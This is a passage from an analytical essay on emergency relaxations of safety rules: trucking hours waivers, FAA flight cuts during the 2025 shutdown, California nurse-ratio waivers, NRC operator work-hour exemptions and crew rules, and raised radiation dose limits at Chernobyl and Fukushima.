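FMCSA kept renewing the declaration but narrowed it. At first it gave relief from most federal truck safety rules, including those on vehicle maintenance. By August 2022 it gave relief only from the limits on driving time. CDLLife reported that the agency justified that month's extension partly by "substantial ongoing use" of the relief. The agency gave no count of drivers or trips with that phrase, so the use could have been widespread or concentrated in a few companies.

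By then the American Trucking Associations, the industry's main association, wanted the relief to end. It told FMCSA that most of its members no longer needed the relief and worried that others might use it to get around the hours rules. The Truck Safety Coalition, which rarely agrees with the association, also opposed another extension, according to FreightWaves. Companies that keep to the limits have good reason to object when their competitors do not have to.

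The declaration expired on October 15, 2022, after 31 months (Land Line, *COVID-19 emergency declaration ends*, 2022). According to NACS, the convenience store association, Robin Hutcheson, who headed FMCSA, said the agency had looked at who was using the relief, the comments it had received and the state of the pandemic.

The coalition also pointed out that deaths in truck crashes had risen 13 percent between 2020 and 2021. This is weak evidence against the waiver, which was in force for more than nine months of 2020 and all of 2021, so the comparison is mostly between two periods under the same relaxed rule. Traffic was also recovering from the lockdowns of spring 2020. A better test would compare crashes per mile between drivers who used the waiver and similar drivers who did not. General research on fatigue makes it likely that the waiver added some danger, but these figures cannot show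 how much.

The pandemic declaration was unusual, but shorter suspensions are common. When a governor declares an emergency after a storm or flood, federal rules automatically relax for drivers bringing help. This relief used to cover many safety rules, whether or not they slowed the aid. In October 2023 FMCSA limited it to the hours rules and cut it from 30 days to 14. Transport Topics reported that the agency had first proposed five days. *Clarification to the Applicability of Emergency Exemptions* (2023) explains that the change was meant to fit the relief to the emergency.

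Under the 2023 rule, driver shortages, strikes and supply shortages caused by market forces also no longer count as emergencies, according to Safety+Health's *FMCSA final rule scales back scope of regulatory relief during emergencies*. Otherwise, a company whose drivers had walked out might have asked its remaining drivers to work longer hours. Presidential declarations still bring 30 days of the broader relief (EHS Daily Advisor's *FMCSA Limits Emergency Exemptions*), and shortages of home heating fuel have their own rules.

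Some of the tightening may not last. In January 2026 FMCSA proposed returning to 30 days for regional emergencies, after several groups petitioned it to reconsider.

### Aircraft and the flight cuts of 2025

During the pandemic, American aviation regulators mostly postponed checks on people who were already qualified. In spring 2020 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let many pilots fly for a few more months after their medical certificates expired, and gave airlines longer to complete some recurrent training, because pilots were having trouble getting to doctors and flight simulators. Airliners still flew with two pilots. Delaying a medical examination by a few months probably added little risk for most pilots. Late training was more worrying because the collapse in travel had also left many of them short of practice.

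The FAA responded differently when it ran short of air traffic controllers during the government shutdown of autumn 2025. Controllers had to work without pay from October 3 to November 12, and some stopped coming in. The FAA ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 of the busiest airports rather than have the remaining controllers handle more aircraft each or work longer shifts.

The planned cuts to scheduled domestic flights between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. began at 4 percent on November 7 and were to reach 10 percent a week later. The FAA also restricted some visual landing approaches, kept parachutists away from understaffed facilities and allowed commercial space launches only at night. The FAA warned in its order that unpredictable staff shortages were "driving fatigue" among controllers, according to *FAA Issues Emergency Order Restricting Air Carrier Operations at 40 Airports*, a summary by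 the American Association of Airport Executives.

Before acting, the agency had reviewed October's confidential safety reports from people who use the air traffic system. According to the FAA's *Cancellation of Emergency Order*, it found signs of growing stress, especially at the 40 airports, and the stress correlated with staffing. These were warning signs, not proof that an accident was coming. Safety may not have been the only motive, since the shutdown was also the subject of a bitter political fight and canceled flights made its effects obvious to travelers.

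The agency eased the cuts as controllers returned. Alerts about controller shortages fell from a peak of 81 to four on November 12, according to the Mahomet Daily, and officials kept the cuts at 6 percent that day instead of raising them. They lowered the cuts to 3 percent on November 15 and ended them two days later.

This choice was easier than it would have been in a war for several reasons. A canceled flight costs money and disrupts plans but seldom endangers anyone. Passengers could often travel later, whereas the army could not wait for its fuel when officials waived crew rules in 1943. The FAA employs the controllers and can limit traffic, so it could match traffic to the number of controllers within days. Airlines also bore much of the cost.

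### Hospitals

Many hospitals also reduced their work in 2020 by postponing surgery that could wait, but they could not delay treating people who were struggling to breathe.

Federal rules require American hospitals to have enough nurses but set no number of patients per nurse. The federal Medicare agency's blanket waivers, issued from March 2020, therefore dealt more with who could do a task and where. For example, nurse anesthetists could work without a doctor's supervision if their state allowed it, and hospitals could treat patients in buildings not designed for the purpose. According to the California Hospital Association (2021), waiving a federal requirement did not waive the state one, or vice versa, even where the two were identical.

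California does limit how many patients a hospital may assign to each nurse. The state broadly suspended its hospital licensing rules in the spring of 2020, but that suspension expired on June 30. Hospitals then had to apply for narrower waivers. On December 11, as COVID-19 patients filled intensive care units, the state created a faster procedure, under which a hospital could use higher limits as soon as it submitted a form. California Hospital Association's *COVID-19* (2020) lists the increases. They reduced each patient's share of a nurse's time by a quarter to a third:

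| Unit | Usual limit of patients per nurse | Limit under the waiver | Each patient's share of a 12-hour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 2 | 3 | 6 hours to 4 |
| Step-down (between intensive care and an ordinary ward) | 3 | 4 | 4 hours to 3 |
| Telemetry (electronic heart monitoring) | 4 | 6 | 3 hours to 2 |
| Emergency department | 4 | 6 | 3 hours to 2 |
| Ordinary medical and surgical wards | 5 | 7 | 2.4 hours to 1.7 |

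An example shows what hospitals gained from this. An intensive care unit with 12 patients and two patients per nurse needs six nurses on duty, or 1,008 nurse-hours a week. If each nurse works three 12-hour shifts, or 36 hours, the unit needs 28 nurses. Now suppose a quarter of them catch the virus, leaving 21. The manager has three basic choices:

| Choice with 21 nurses | Hours per nurse | Patients per nurse | Patients treated |
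|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the working week | 48 | 2 | 12 |
| Give each nurse more patients | 36 | 2.7 | 12 |
| Close beds | 36 | 2 | 9 |

The first choice keeps the ratio by adding a fourth 12-hour shift, as in the control desk example. California's waiver allowed the second, and the third is equivalent to cutting flights. At the limit of three patients per nurse, the unit could treat its 12 patients with 19 nurses, or 18 patients with the original 28.

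Averages understate the danger because a nurse cannot be at two bedsides at once. Suppose each patient needs urgent attention 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. If a nurse has two patients, both will need her at once 1 percent of the time. If she has three, at least two will need her at once 2.8 percent of the time. Increasing her workload by half therefore nearly triples the clashes. In a real unit other nurses can help, though they have less time to spare when they also have three patients.

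Many hospitals used the faster procedure. At least 250 of California's roughly 400 hospitals had 60-day waivers, according to The Independent, and the nurses' union counted more than 300 waivers. WNYC's *California Is Overriding Its Limits On Nurse Workloads As COVID-19 Surges* reports that Nerissa Black, a telemetry nurse in Valencia, had to look after six patients instead of four, and that many of her patients had COVID-19 and had also had a stroke or heart attack.

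The union opposed the waivers throughout, arguing that the ratios prevent errors and burnout and that COVID-19 patients needed more care than usual. One of its officials told KQED that an additional patient in intensive care was "literally a matter of life and death" for the others. The hospitals' association replied that its members needed flexibility to handle sudden, unpredictable surges (Becker's Hospital Review's *California waivers of hospital staffing ratios to expire Feb 8*). The union was right about the risk to patients already admitted, but the hospitals also had to consider those still waiting for a bed.

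The state treated the higher limits as temporary. Hospitals with waivers had to keep trying to return to the required staffing, and the state offered to share the cost of contract staff (California Department of Public Health, *Maintain Efforts to Increase Staffing Levels*). The relaxed rules were due to end on March 1, 2021 (Muller, 2021, *Nurses Contend with the Suspension of Regulatory Nurse-to-Patient Ratios*). The state ended the ratio waivers three weeks early, on February 8, but made exceptions case by case after asking hospitals whether contract staff would remove the need for a waiver (California Hospital Association, *Changes Announced to Nurse Staffing Ratio, Space Waivers*).

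Research from before the pandemic gives the union's argument a good deal of support. *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (Aiken et al., 2002) compared surgical patients at 168 Pennsylvania hospitals. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7 percent higher odds of dying within 30 days. If 20 patients in 1,000 would otherwise die, that means one or two more deaths per 1,000. But hospitals with more nurses may also have better equipment or doctors, which could account for part of the difference.

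Needleman and colleagues (2011), in *Nurse Staffing and Inpatient Hospital Mortality*, avoided much of this problem by comparing patients within one large hospital. They found that a patient's risk of death rose by about 2 percent for each shift on which the ward fell well short of its staffing target. Cook and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of a Hospital Nurse Staffing Mandate on Patient Health Outcomes*, found that California's law increased staffing at hospitals that had been below the limits, but they could not detect an improvement in either of the two patient safety measures they examined.

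These studies cover ordinary times, and the Pennsylvania figure comes from surgical patients, so it may not apply to a COVID-19 unit where each nurse goes from two patients to three. Comparing California's death rates before and during the waivers would not show the waivers' effect either, because hospitals asked for them as they filled with very sick people. The effect also depends on what would otherwise have happened to the third patient. If another hospital had a bed and a nurse to spare, the waiver probably made care worse for all three. If the patient would otherwise have had no intensive care, a third of a nurse's time may have saved a life, though the other two patients were less safe.

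## Nuclear control rooms: work-hour exemptions and permission to break the licence

When California's hospitals ran short of nurses in 2020, the state let each nurse take more patients. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), expecting a similar shortage at nuclear plants, let operators work longer hours but did not reduce the number required on duty. Few workplaces have a legal minimum crew as strict as a reactor's, even though a reactor at steady power may run for hours without anyone touching the main controls.

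### The crew and its hours

The NRC published the crew minimum in July 1983, four years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Section 50.54(m) of its regulations requires a plant with one running reactor to have at least two senior operators and two other operators on site at all times. Senior operators hold a higher licence that lets them direct the others. One of them must be in the control room whenever the reactor is running, and a licensed person must stay at the controls. A reactor that has shut down still needs a crew, though a smaller one, because its fuel keeps producing heat.

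Plants cannot easily replace these people. An operator's licence covers a particular plant, and training for it usually takes more than a year.

Older NRC guidelines set a ceiling of 72 hours a week, and in 2008 the agency added detailed, binding limits to Part 26 of its regulations, which covers fitness for duty. According to eCFR's *Work hours*, operators on 12-hour shifts must average at least 2.5 days off a week. That leaves at most 4.5 shifts, or 54 hours, which is also the weekly average limit for plants that choose to count hours instead of days off. A plant can waive the limits for one person at a time. The eCFR requires a face-to-face assessment no more than four hours before the extra work begins, and a written record of the reasons.

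### The pandemic exemptions

On March 28, 2020, Ho Nieh, who ran the NRC's reactor office, wrote to the industry offering relief from these limits. Under the NRC's *Planned Actions Related to the Requirements for Work Hour Controls* (2020), a company could apply if it ran an operating power reactor, the pandemic had affected its staffing, and it could not keep to the normal limits but could put its own fatigue controls in place. It was supposed to apply at least 24 hours before it expected to exceed the limits, and a senior manager could do so by email. An exemption lasted 60 days, and the plant could then ask for another.

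| | Normal limit for operators | Limit under the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in any 24 | 16 | 16 |
| Hours in any 48 | 26 | No separate limit |
| Hours in any 7 days | 72 | 86 |
| Break between shifts | 10 hours (8 for some schedule changes) | 10 hours |
| Longer rest | 34 hours in any 9 days | No more than 14 days of 12-hour shifts in a row |
| Days off when working 12-hour shifts | 2.5 a week on average, or about 11 in 30 days | 6 in 30 days |

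An operator could therefore work seven 12-hour shifts in a week instead of six. The conditions also allowed two 16-hour shifts with ten hours between them, or 32 hours of work in a 48-hour period. The cut in days off was less new, because Part 26 already lets operators drop to three days off in 15 during the first 60 days of an outage, when a plant shuts its reactor down for refueling or repairs.

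By a rough calculation, the exemption meant a plant could lose nearly a quarter of its operators and still put the required four on every shift. Filling four posts in two 12-hour shifts a day takes 240 operator shifts over 30 days. An operator can work about 19 of these under the normal limits, so the plant needs 13 people. Under the exemption each can work 24, so ten are enough. Real plants employ more, to allow for leave and training.

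Workers still had to watch one another for signs of fatigue and report their own, and the NRC could cancel an exemption. Self-reporting was a lot to ask of tired people, since an operator who declared himself unfit would leave his colleagues to cover the shift. The NRC had also told its resident inspectors, who normally work at the plants, to work remotely, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC grants work hour exemptions to nuclear plants* (2020). It promised that they would be available to review any problems with fatigue, but an inspector at home could not easily judge how alert a crew was after its fourteenth night in a row.

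Guidance from the NRC (2020) gave project managers three days to decide on exemption requests, using a checklist and an approval letter that the technical staff had already cleared. Managers could not use this procedure to accept weaker conditions or demand stricter ones. Companies had to apply separately for each plant. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About COVID-19 Part 26 Work Hour Control Exemption* explains that a plant could qualify without any infected workers, because measures to slow the spread of the virus could also leave it short of staff. The exemption could cover every group of workers under the hours limits, even if the shortage affected only one group.

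By April 18, 2020, seven plants with 13 reactors had exemptions from work-hour limits. That November the NRC extended the fast procedure beyond the end of the year but asked plants to justify their hardship and consider the cumulative effects on workers, according to NRC's *10 CFR Part 26 Work Hour Requirements*. In February 2021 it granted exemptions to four more plants, Calvert Cliffs, Comanche Peak, LaSalle and Nine Mile Point, which have two reactors each. NRC's *Issuance of Multiple Exemptions in Response to COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021) lists two of these exemptions as answers to "subsequent" requests, so at least two of the plants had asked before. None of the four was among the original seven. At least 11 plants with 21 reactors therefore received exemptions, a little over a fifth of the reactors then running in the United States. The true total is probably higher, because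 the April 2020 and February 2021 lists leave out most of 2020. Some plants may have asked as a precaution and hardly used the extra hours.

The NRC does not appear to have published any comparison of errors or fatigue between exempted plants and others. When it proposed in 2026 to use the same conditions again, it noted that it had authorized them during the pandemic but gave no figures on how they had worked. The absence of a known accident is weak evidence that the longer hours were safe, since serious reactor accidents are rare even with tired crews. Records of smaller mistakes would be more informative.

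The NRC limited its flexibility by keeping the minimum crew requirement in force. World Nuclear News quotes the agency as saying that plants would have to shut down "if they cannot appropriately staff their facilities".

No American plant is known to have reached that point, so the pandemic did not test whether the NRC would have enforced its rule. Its answer to another question suggests it would have been reluctant to. Asked whether shutting all the reactors until the pandemic passed would ease the staffing problem, the NRC replied, "In general, yes", but added that a country in a health emergency needed the electricity. Demand for power had fallen that spring, and a grid can usually manage without one plant. The NRC would have found it much harder to insist on the minimum if many plants had run out of operators during a heat wave.

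### Permission to depart from the licence

In April 1983 the NRC added paragraphs (x) and (y), the deviation clause described earlier, to section 50.54 of its reactor rules. The clause lets a senior operator approve a breach of the licence when no step the licence allows seems able to protect the public in time.

The clause was one of the reforms that followed Three Mile Island. Licence writers can set limits only for the accidents they foresee, and the crew that night faced one that neither their training nor their instruments made clear. They cut back the emergency cooling water partly because they had learned never to let the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure in the cooling system, fill completely. That advice was usually sound, but following it that night helped to uncover the fuel. Permission to break the licence addresses a related danger, that a crew understands what is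 happening but holds back because the right action would be a violation. It would not have corrected the Three Mile Island crew's mistake.

Suppose a plant has lost its cooling pumps and a fire engine could pump river water into the reactor through a connection that the licence does not allow. The plant could lose the reactor while waiting for a formal change to the licence. Under the clause, the senior operator on shift can approve the connection at once, and the plant must report the departure to the NRC within an hour. The NRC's security rules give senior operators a similar power over the guards, so in a hurricane, for example, they can approve bringing guards in from exposed posts.

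The minimum crew size is one of the conditions in section 50.54, so the clause could in principle allow a plant to breach that too. For example, a senior operator might send a colleague out to close a valve by hand, even if this left too few people in the control room. But the clause does not cover a plant that only wants to keep selling electricity while half its operators are ill, because running the reactor is rarely the only immediate way to protect the public. Plants in that position in 2020 had to apply for exemptions.

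The clause does not require the senior operator to be at the plant. In practice, someone there makes the decision because the crew minimum keeps senior operators on site. Under new rules for small reactors, the person making the decision may be somewhere else.

### New rules for smaller and more distant crews

Companies that design small reactors want to run them with fewer operators than the 1983 rule requires, and some want to run them remotely. Long before the current rush to build reactors, the NRC wrote guidance on exemptions from the crew minimum because it expected automation to change crew sizes. Part 53, a new set of licensing rules that took effect on April 29, 2026, gives future plants a way to use smaller crews without an exemption. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes it as a path to customized operator staffing based on analysis.

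Part 53 has no fixed table of crew sizes. The company proposes a staffing plan and the NRC approves it along with the licence, according to eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*. If the plant relies on people to limit an accident, the company must study how operators work to show that its proposed crew can keep the plant safe. Plants whose design can limit an accident without human action need only enough operators to monitor the reactor continuously and ensure that someone is always responsible for it. Perkins Coie, a law firm, notes that these plants can use "generally licensed" operators in place of individually licensed ones.

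Part 53 still requires people to run a reactor. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* allows only an operator to work the controls and requires the approved crew until the owner has permanently removed the fuel. But operators need not be beside the reactor, as long as they can shut it down "from their location". The new rules also keep the old deviation clause almost word for word, except that a generally licensed operator can approve a departure from the licence at the simpler plants. If that operator works in another city, the approval can come from there.

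Part 57, which the NRC proposed in May 2026 in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*, would go further. It would cover very small reactors and others whose accidents would do little harm. The law firm Pillsbury lists support for autonomous operation among the proposal's features, and Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* reports that the NRC asked for public comment on both remote and autonomous operation. The proposal would also loosen the fitness rules. Pillsbury explains that a company could write its own program for testing and managing its workers if, for instance, the reactor needed no operator action to keep the radiation dose from an accident below a low limit.

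An emergency was not the main reason for either set of rules. In an act signed in January 2019, before the pandemic and the present administration, Congress asked for the licensing rules that became Part 53. For Part 57, the NRC emphasized speed, scale and savings of $3.76 billion to $11.84 billion. Nieh, by then the agency's chairman, called it a major step toward modernizing licensing. President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, and in May 2025 he ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. But the case for smaller crews rests on reactor design and staffing costs, and companies would have made it without a declared emergency.

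Emergencies matter more in a second proposal, from June 2026, which would permanently add the pandemic conditions to Part 26. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would let a plant use alternative limits like those of 2020 for up to 60 days whenever unavoidable outside conditions, such as a storm, an epidemic or a failure of local infrastructure, kept its staff on site. The plant would not have to ask first, but it would need an exemption to go past 60 days. The agency based the proposal on Trump's May 2025 order and mentioned the energy emergency only as background. The proposal is narrower than the 2020 relief in one respect, because the earlier relief also covered plants whose workers went home between shifts. The proposal would also end the annual fatigue reports that plants send to the NRC. The agency argues that waivers have become steadily rarer since 2009 and that inspectors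 could still see the records, but without the reports it would be harder to notice if waivers became common again.

Plants can also get work-hour exemptions without an emergency. Palisades, a Michigan plant whose owner has been working to restart it, received a 60-day exemption in the winter of 2025 to 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plant Gets All-Nighter OK*. It let some staff follow the outage schedule after two weeks of shorter hours. A second exemption followed in the spring, with at least four weeks of lighter work.

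Neither 2026 proposal appears to have become final by late October. On October 22 the NRC finalized a different rule, on the use of data from government demonstration reactors, and called it the first major change to reactor regulations since Trump ordered faster reviews, according to Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026). That description omits Part 53, which was already under way when he gave the order.

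## Exposure limits for emergency workers

Workers responding to a reactor accident absorb radiation and must be replaced when they reach the legal dose limit, so a site can run out of workers even when none of them is ill or tired. Governments have raised the limit when too few people were available who could do the job.

### How doses and limits work

A *dose* is the amount of radiation a person's body has absorbed, weighted for the harm it can do. It is measured in sieverts, but one sievert is a dangerous dose, so regulators mostly use thousandths of a sievert, or millisieverts (mSv). Soviet officials used the rem, which equals 10 mSv.

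| Dose | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| 2.4 mSv | A year of natural background radiation |
| About 10 mSv | A typical CT scan |
| 20 mSv a year | Japan's ordinary limit for radiation workers, averaged over five years |
| 50 mSv | The most a Japanese worker may receive in any one of those years |
| 250 mSv | The emergency limit at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 |
| About 1,000 mSv | Roughly where acute radiation sickness begins, if the dose comes quickly |

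Acute radiation sickness destroys bone marrow and can kill within weeks. Smaller doses cause no immediate illness but probably raise the risk of cancer years later. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Station*, an article for health workers, estimates that 250 mSv adds 1 to 2 percentage points to a natural lifetime cancer risk of about 40 percent. An emergency limit of 250 mSv therefore allows some added cancer risk but keeps doses well below those that cause acute sickness.

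Most countries base their exposure rules on advice from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). For emergencies, it recommends *reference levels*, which are doses that planners should generally not plan to exceed. A level becomes a binding limit only if a government makes it one. *Radiological protection of people and the environment* (Kai, Homma and colleagues, 2020), the ICRP's current advice, sets the level for people responding at the damaged plant at 100 mSv. It allows "a few hundred millisieverts" in exceptional circumstances, to save lives or stop the plant from deteriorating into a catastrophe. After the first phase of the accident, the exception ends, and in the long term the level falls to 20 mSv a year.

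### Chernobyl

When reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986, some of the plant staff and firefighters there that night absorbed doses more than 25 times the limit the army later adopted. Doctors confirmed acute radiation sickness in 134 people, 28 of whom died within four months, according to *Health effects due to radiation from the Chernobyl accident* (2008), a review by the United Nations committee on radiation (UNSCEAR).

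Soviet commanders then argued for weeks about how much radiation the soldiers cleaning up could take. The military medical service wanted the peacetime figure of 250 mSv, and the department for radiation defense wanted the wartime figure of 500. Yuri Skaletsky and Oleg Nasvit describe the dispute in a chapter of Imanaka's *Multi-side Approach to the Realities of the Chernobyl NPP Accident* (2008). The Kiev military district set its own limits in early May, and on May 21 the Defense Ministry settled on 250 mSv for everyone. In the meantime, the doses that soldiers received depended heavily on which limit their unit used:

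| Unit, April and May 1986 | Limit | Average dose in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Special chemical unit, under the radiation defense department | 500 mSv | 542 mSv |
| Kiev district chemical unit | 250 mSv | 267 mSv |
| Kiev district air force | 240 mSv | 216 mSv |

The samples are small, at 25 to 38 men each. Still, the airmen received less than half the special chemical unit's dose, even though flying over the open reactor was at least as dangerous as the unit's work.

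The limit also determined how soon cleanup workers had to leave. Chornobyl NPP's *May* (2011), the plant's own history, says that about 6,000 people worked in shifts around the clock to clear the ground near the reactor, and that some 2,000 of them had reached 250 mSv and left before September.

In one civil defense regiment, 74 percent of the doses recorded in the first year fell between 200 and 250 mSv. Some researchers suspected that officers had invented the figures. Skaletsky and Nasvit think that commanders mostly sent men home as they neared the limit, though they accept that some falsification happened. Soldiers also had a reason to want a high reading, since anyone who reached 250 mSv received a bonus of up to five months' pay. Few men had their own dosimeters. Officers usually gave one dosimeter to a whole group or estimated doses by multiplying the radiation level by the hours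 worked, and these methods could be wrong by a factor of several.

The army later cut the limit to 100 mSv. The same regiment's average dose fell from 221 mSv in the first half of 1987 to 107 mSv in the second. By 1990 soldiers were receiving no more than 50 mSv.

UNSCEAR counts 530,000 recovery workers, with an average dose of about 120 mSv. The most exposed were generally among the 226,000 who worked within 30 kilometers of the reactor in 1986 and 1987, according to OECD NEA's *Chernobyl*. Bad planning, as well as the limit, added to the number of people exposed. Skaletsky and Nasvit report that 7,300 soldiers built a 200-kilometer fence in 13 days, mostly by hand, and that specialists thought a fifth as many could have done it with better planning and equipment.

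The link between radiation and later cancers is less certain than its link to the early deaths. UNSCEAR found signs of more leukemia and cataracts among workers with higher doses, but called the leukemia evidence far from conclusive. Two Russian studies linked higher doses to deaths from other cancers, but other results were mixed. Recovery workers also have yearly medical examinations, so doctors find tumors in them that they would miss in other people. UNSCEAR declined to project a death toll for populations that received low doses because it considered the uncertainty unacceptable, not because it had concluded that there would be no deaths.

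### Clearing the roof

The explosion threw fuel and graphite onto the roof of the neighboring reactor 3, which the government wanted back in service by the end of 1987. Officials first tried to clear the debris with machines. The designers of the Soviet moon rovers built a remote-controlled bulldozer, the STR-1, in less than two months. It weighed about a ton, moved at under half a kilometer an hour and carried its electronics in a lead-shielded box. It worked on the roofs from August 8 to October 10, but *STR-1 Specialized transport robot*, which draws on a book by its designers, concludes that neither it nor the other robots were decisive. People still had to set up, maintain and retrieve the robots.

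Three robots from West Germany's nuclear emergency service did worse. They failed soon after they arrived because an uneven power supply burned out their electronics, according to the CIA's *Soviet Use of Imported and Domestic Robots for Chernobyl' Cleanup Operations* (1987), an intelligence report that the agency had not fully evaluated. Yuri Semiolenko, the official in charge of decontamination, later told a robotics conference that radiation, moisture and debris had caused one device after another to fail. He also blamed bureaucratic ineptness and the lack of an agreement with the United States for the failure to use American robots, according to Anderson's *Soviet Official Admits That Robots Couldn't Handle Chernobyl Cleanup*.

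On September 18 a Defense Ministry commission arrived to decide whether soldiers should clear the roof. It was flatly against this at first, according to Chernobyl History's *Cleaning of the 3-rd Chernobyl power unit*, but the government commission running the cleanup gave the army the job anyway. Scouts with dosimeters went up first and worked out 660 routes. Soldiers followed with shovels, brooms and buckets, and each could stay up to three minutes.

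The dose limit for work on the roof was 200 mSv. Semiolenko described radiation levels of 1,000 rads an hour, or roughly 10,000 mSv an hour. At that rate a man would reach the limit in 72 seconds, so he could work for three minutes without exceeding it only in less radioactive spots. Chernobyl History gives the average dose as 100 mSv.

Skaletsky and Nasvit count 3,026 soldiers on the roof between September 19 and October 2. Chernobyl History counts 1,021 in September and another 1,500 in December. The roof crews had better dose checks than almost anyone else in the cleanup because each man's dose had to be read from a dosimeter. But the 200 mSv limit came from a general's guidance, not an order. It also covered only the roof work, so some men who had already worked elsewhere at Chernobyl finished with total doses above 250 mSv.

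In late September, while soldiers were clearing the roof, a West German company signed a $40 million contract to supply more robots, according to the CIA's *Soviet Purchase of West German Robots for Decontamination at Chernobyl* (1986). Waiting for the robots would have delayed the restart of reactor 3. The fire had been out for months by then, so under the ICRP's present advice the 100 mSv level would probably have applied to the clearance, with no exception for emergencies.

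### Fukushima

Japan's health and labor ministry raised the exposure limit for emergency workers from 100 to 250 mSv on March 14, 2011, three days after a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Crews urgently needed to restore cooling to the reactors, and under the old limit many of those who knew the plant best would soon have had to leave.

*Relationship between haematological data and radiation doses of TEPCO workers* gives a revised count of 138 workers who received more than 100 mSv in March. Two of them exceeded 500 mSv and another four exceeded 250 mSv. Most of the radiation these six received came from material inside their bodies, chiefly radioactive iodine. An ordinary dosimeter worn on the chest does not measure internal exposure, so the workers could not tell in time that they were exceeding the limit.

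The ministry restored the 100 mSv limit for most new workers on November 1 and for nearly everyone else on December 16, when the government declared the reactors stable. About 50 specialists kept the higher limit until the following April. The ministry then changed its permanent rules, which since April 2016 have allowed a 250 mSv limit in any nuclear emergency of comparable severity without a special ordinance.

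The health findings so far are reassuring but limited. *No evidence of thyroid consequences in seven nuclear workers* followed seven of the most exposed workers for ten years and found no thyroid abnormality caused by radiation, even though their thyroids had received between 3.2 and 12 sieverts. Seven people are too few to reveal a modest rise in cancer, and some cancers take longer than ten years to appear. According to *A comparative assessment of major international disasters*, Japan requires yearly checks for emergency workers, with cancer screening for all, eye examinations for those who received more than about 50 mSv, and thyroid tests for those who received more than about 100 mSv. The government pays for the checks of workers who have since lost or changed their jobs.

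### How many people a higher limit saves

Suppose a repair will expose its workers to 10,000 mSv in total (the *collective dose*). If nobody may exceed 100 mSv, the repair needs at least 100 people. Raising the limit to 250 mSv lowers that minimum to 40.

This calculation assumes that every worker starts with no earlier dose, works equally well and goes right up to the limit. It also assumes that the collective dose stays the same however many people share it, which is often wrong. If each worker absorbs 20 mSv just getting to the spot and back, only 80 of the first 100 mSv go into useful work, compared with 230 out of 250:

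| Limit | Useful dose per worker | Workers needed | Collective dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mSv | 80 mSv | 125 | 12,500 mSv |
| 250 mSv | 230 mSv | 44 | About 10,900 mSv |

In this case the higher limit cuts the crew by 65 percent and the total exposure by about 13 percent. If cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, as regulators usually assume, the smaller crew can expect slightly fewer cancers in total, but each member runs about two and a half times the risk.

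The saving matters most when few people can do the job. The Soviet army could replace the soldiers who shoveled, but a plant has few engineers who know where its valves are. Waiting can also reduce exposure, because the iodine released in an accident loses half its radioactivity every eight days, but the crews cooling the reactors at Fukushima could not wait.

### The World Trade Center

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, thousands of people worked in the dust of the collapsed towers in New York. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that enforces workplace safety rules, did not raise any exposure limit, but it used its enforcement discretion and only advised employers.

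OSHA handed out more than 100,000 respirators at the World Trade Center site but did not penalize contractors whose workers went without them. In October 2001, a New York City health official told OSHA the city wanted the respirator rules enforced because "contractors fear" OSHA's penalties, according to EHS Today's *House Dems* (2007). Christine Todd Whitman, former head of the Environmental Protection Agency, later said the order to wear respirators had to come from the city (Medical Xpress (2006)).

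OSHA's *A Dangerous Worksite* presents the agency's approach as a success. Nobody died in the ten-month recovery, and rates of injury and illness were far below the average for the industries involved. That is an achievement on a site full of cranes and unstable steel, but such figures mostly leave out lung disease that develops later. In 2006 doctors at Mount Sinai Hospital reported that about 70 percent of the responders they examined had developed new or worse breathing symptoms while working at the site. Fire department doctors found that firefighters lost as much lung capacity in the year after the attacks as they would normally lose in about 12 years.

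The evidence does not support a congressman's claim at a 2007 hearing that 70 percent of the first responders were sick because OSHA had not enforced its rules. The Mount Sinai patients had chosen to be screened, and symptoms are not always lasting disease. Many people also breathed the thickest dust in the first hours, before any inspector could have enforced the rules. Enforcement might still have prevented a good deal of exposure in the following months.

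Workers at Fukushima had to stop when they reached 250 mSv, and their recorded doses later determined which medical tests they received. At the World Trade Center, no exposure level required an individual worker to stop. Doctors later had to estimate what people had breathed based on when they arrived and how long they stayed. Labor groups worried that OSHA had set a precedent, according to EHS Today's *Congressman Still Waiting for 9/11 Answers*.

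### Consent and orders

Of the roughly 239,000 soldiers in the official count for the whole Chernobyl cleanup, only about 17,000 were career servicemen or regular conscripts. The rest were reservists, whom Skaletsky and Nasvit describe as civilians in uniform. Chernobyl History calls the men who cleared the roof volunteers, but a reservist whose commander asks for volunteers in front of his comrades is not entirely free to refuse. The CIA's 1987 report says that West German technicians knew of Soviet workers who sabotaged equipment to avoid going back to the site. It also repeats a rumor, apparently unconfirmed, that the army had executed soldiers for running away.

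Some argue that nobody should take an emergency dose without understanding the risk and agreeing to it. International guidance leans this way for the most dangerous tasks. *Sievert or Gray* notes that the guidance suggests the highest doses for saving lives and stresses that rescuers should be aware of the risk in those tasks. The argument for ordering workers in is that a burning reactor threatens far more people than its crew, and that relying on volunteers lets the least willing leave the danger to the most conscientious. Armies also order soldiers into worse danger. This argument is strong for the first days at Chernobyl but much weaker for the work on the roof, where soldiers were exposed partly so that the power station could reopen on schedule.

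Ordering people into emergency work can also harm them in ways that a dose limit does not prevent. Skaletsky and Nasvit studied soldiers who fell ill or died during their time at Chernobyl and found that their doses were generally below average. They think the strain of a sudden call-up and rough living conditions aggravated heart disease and other existing illnesses.

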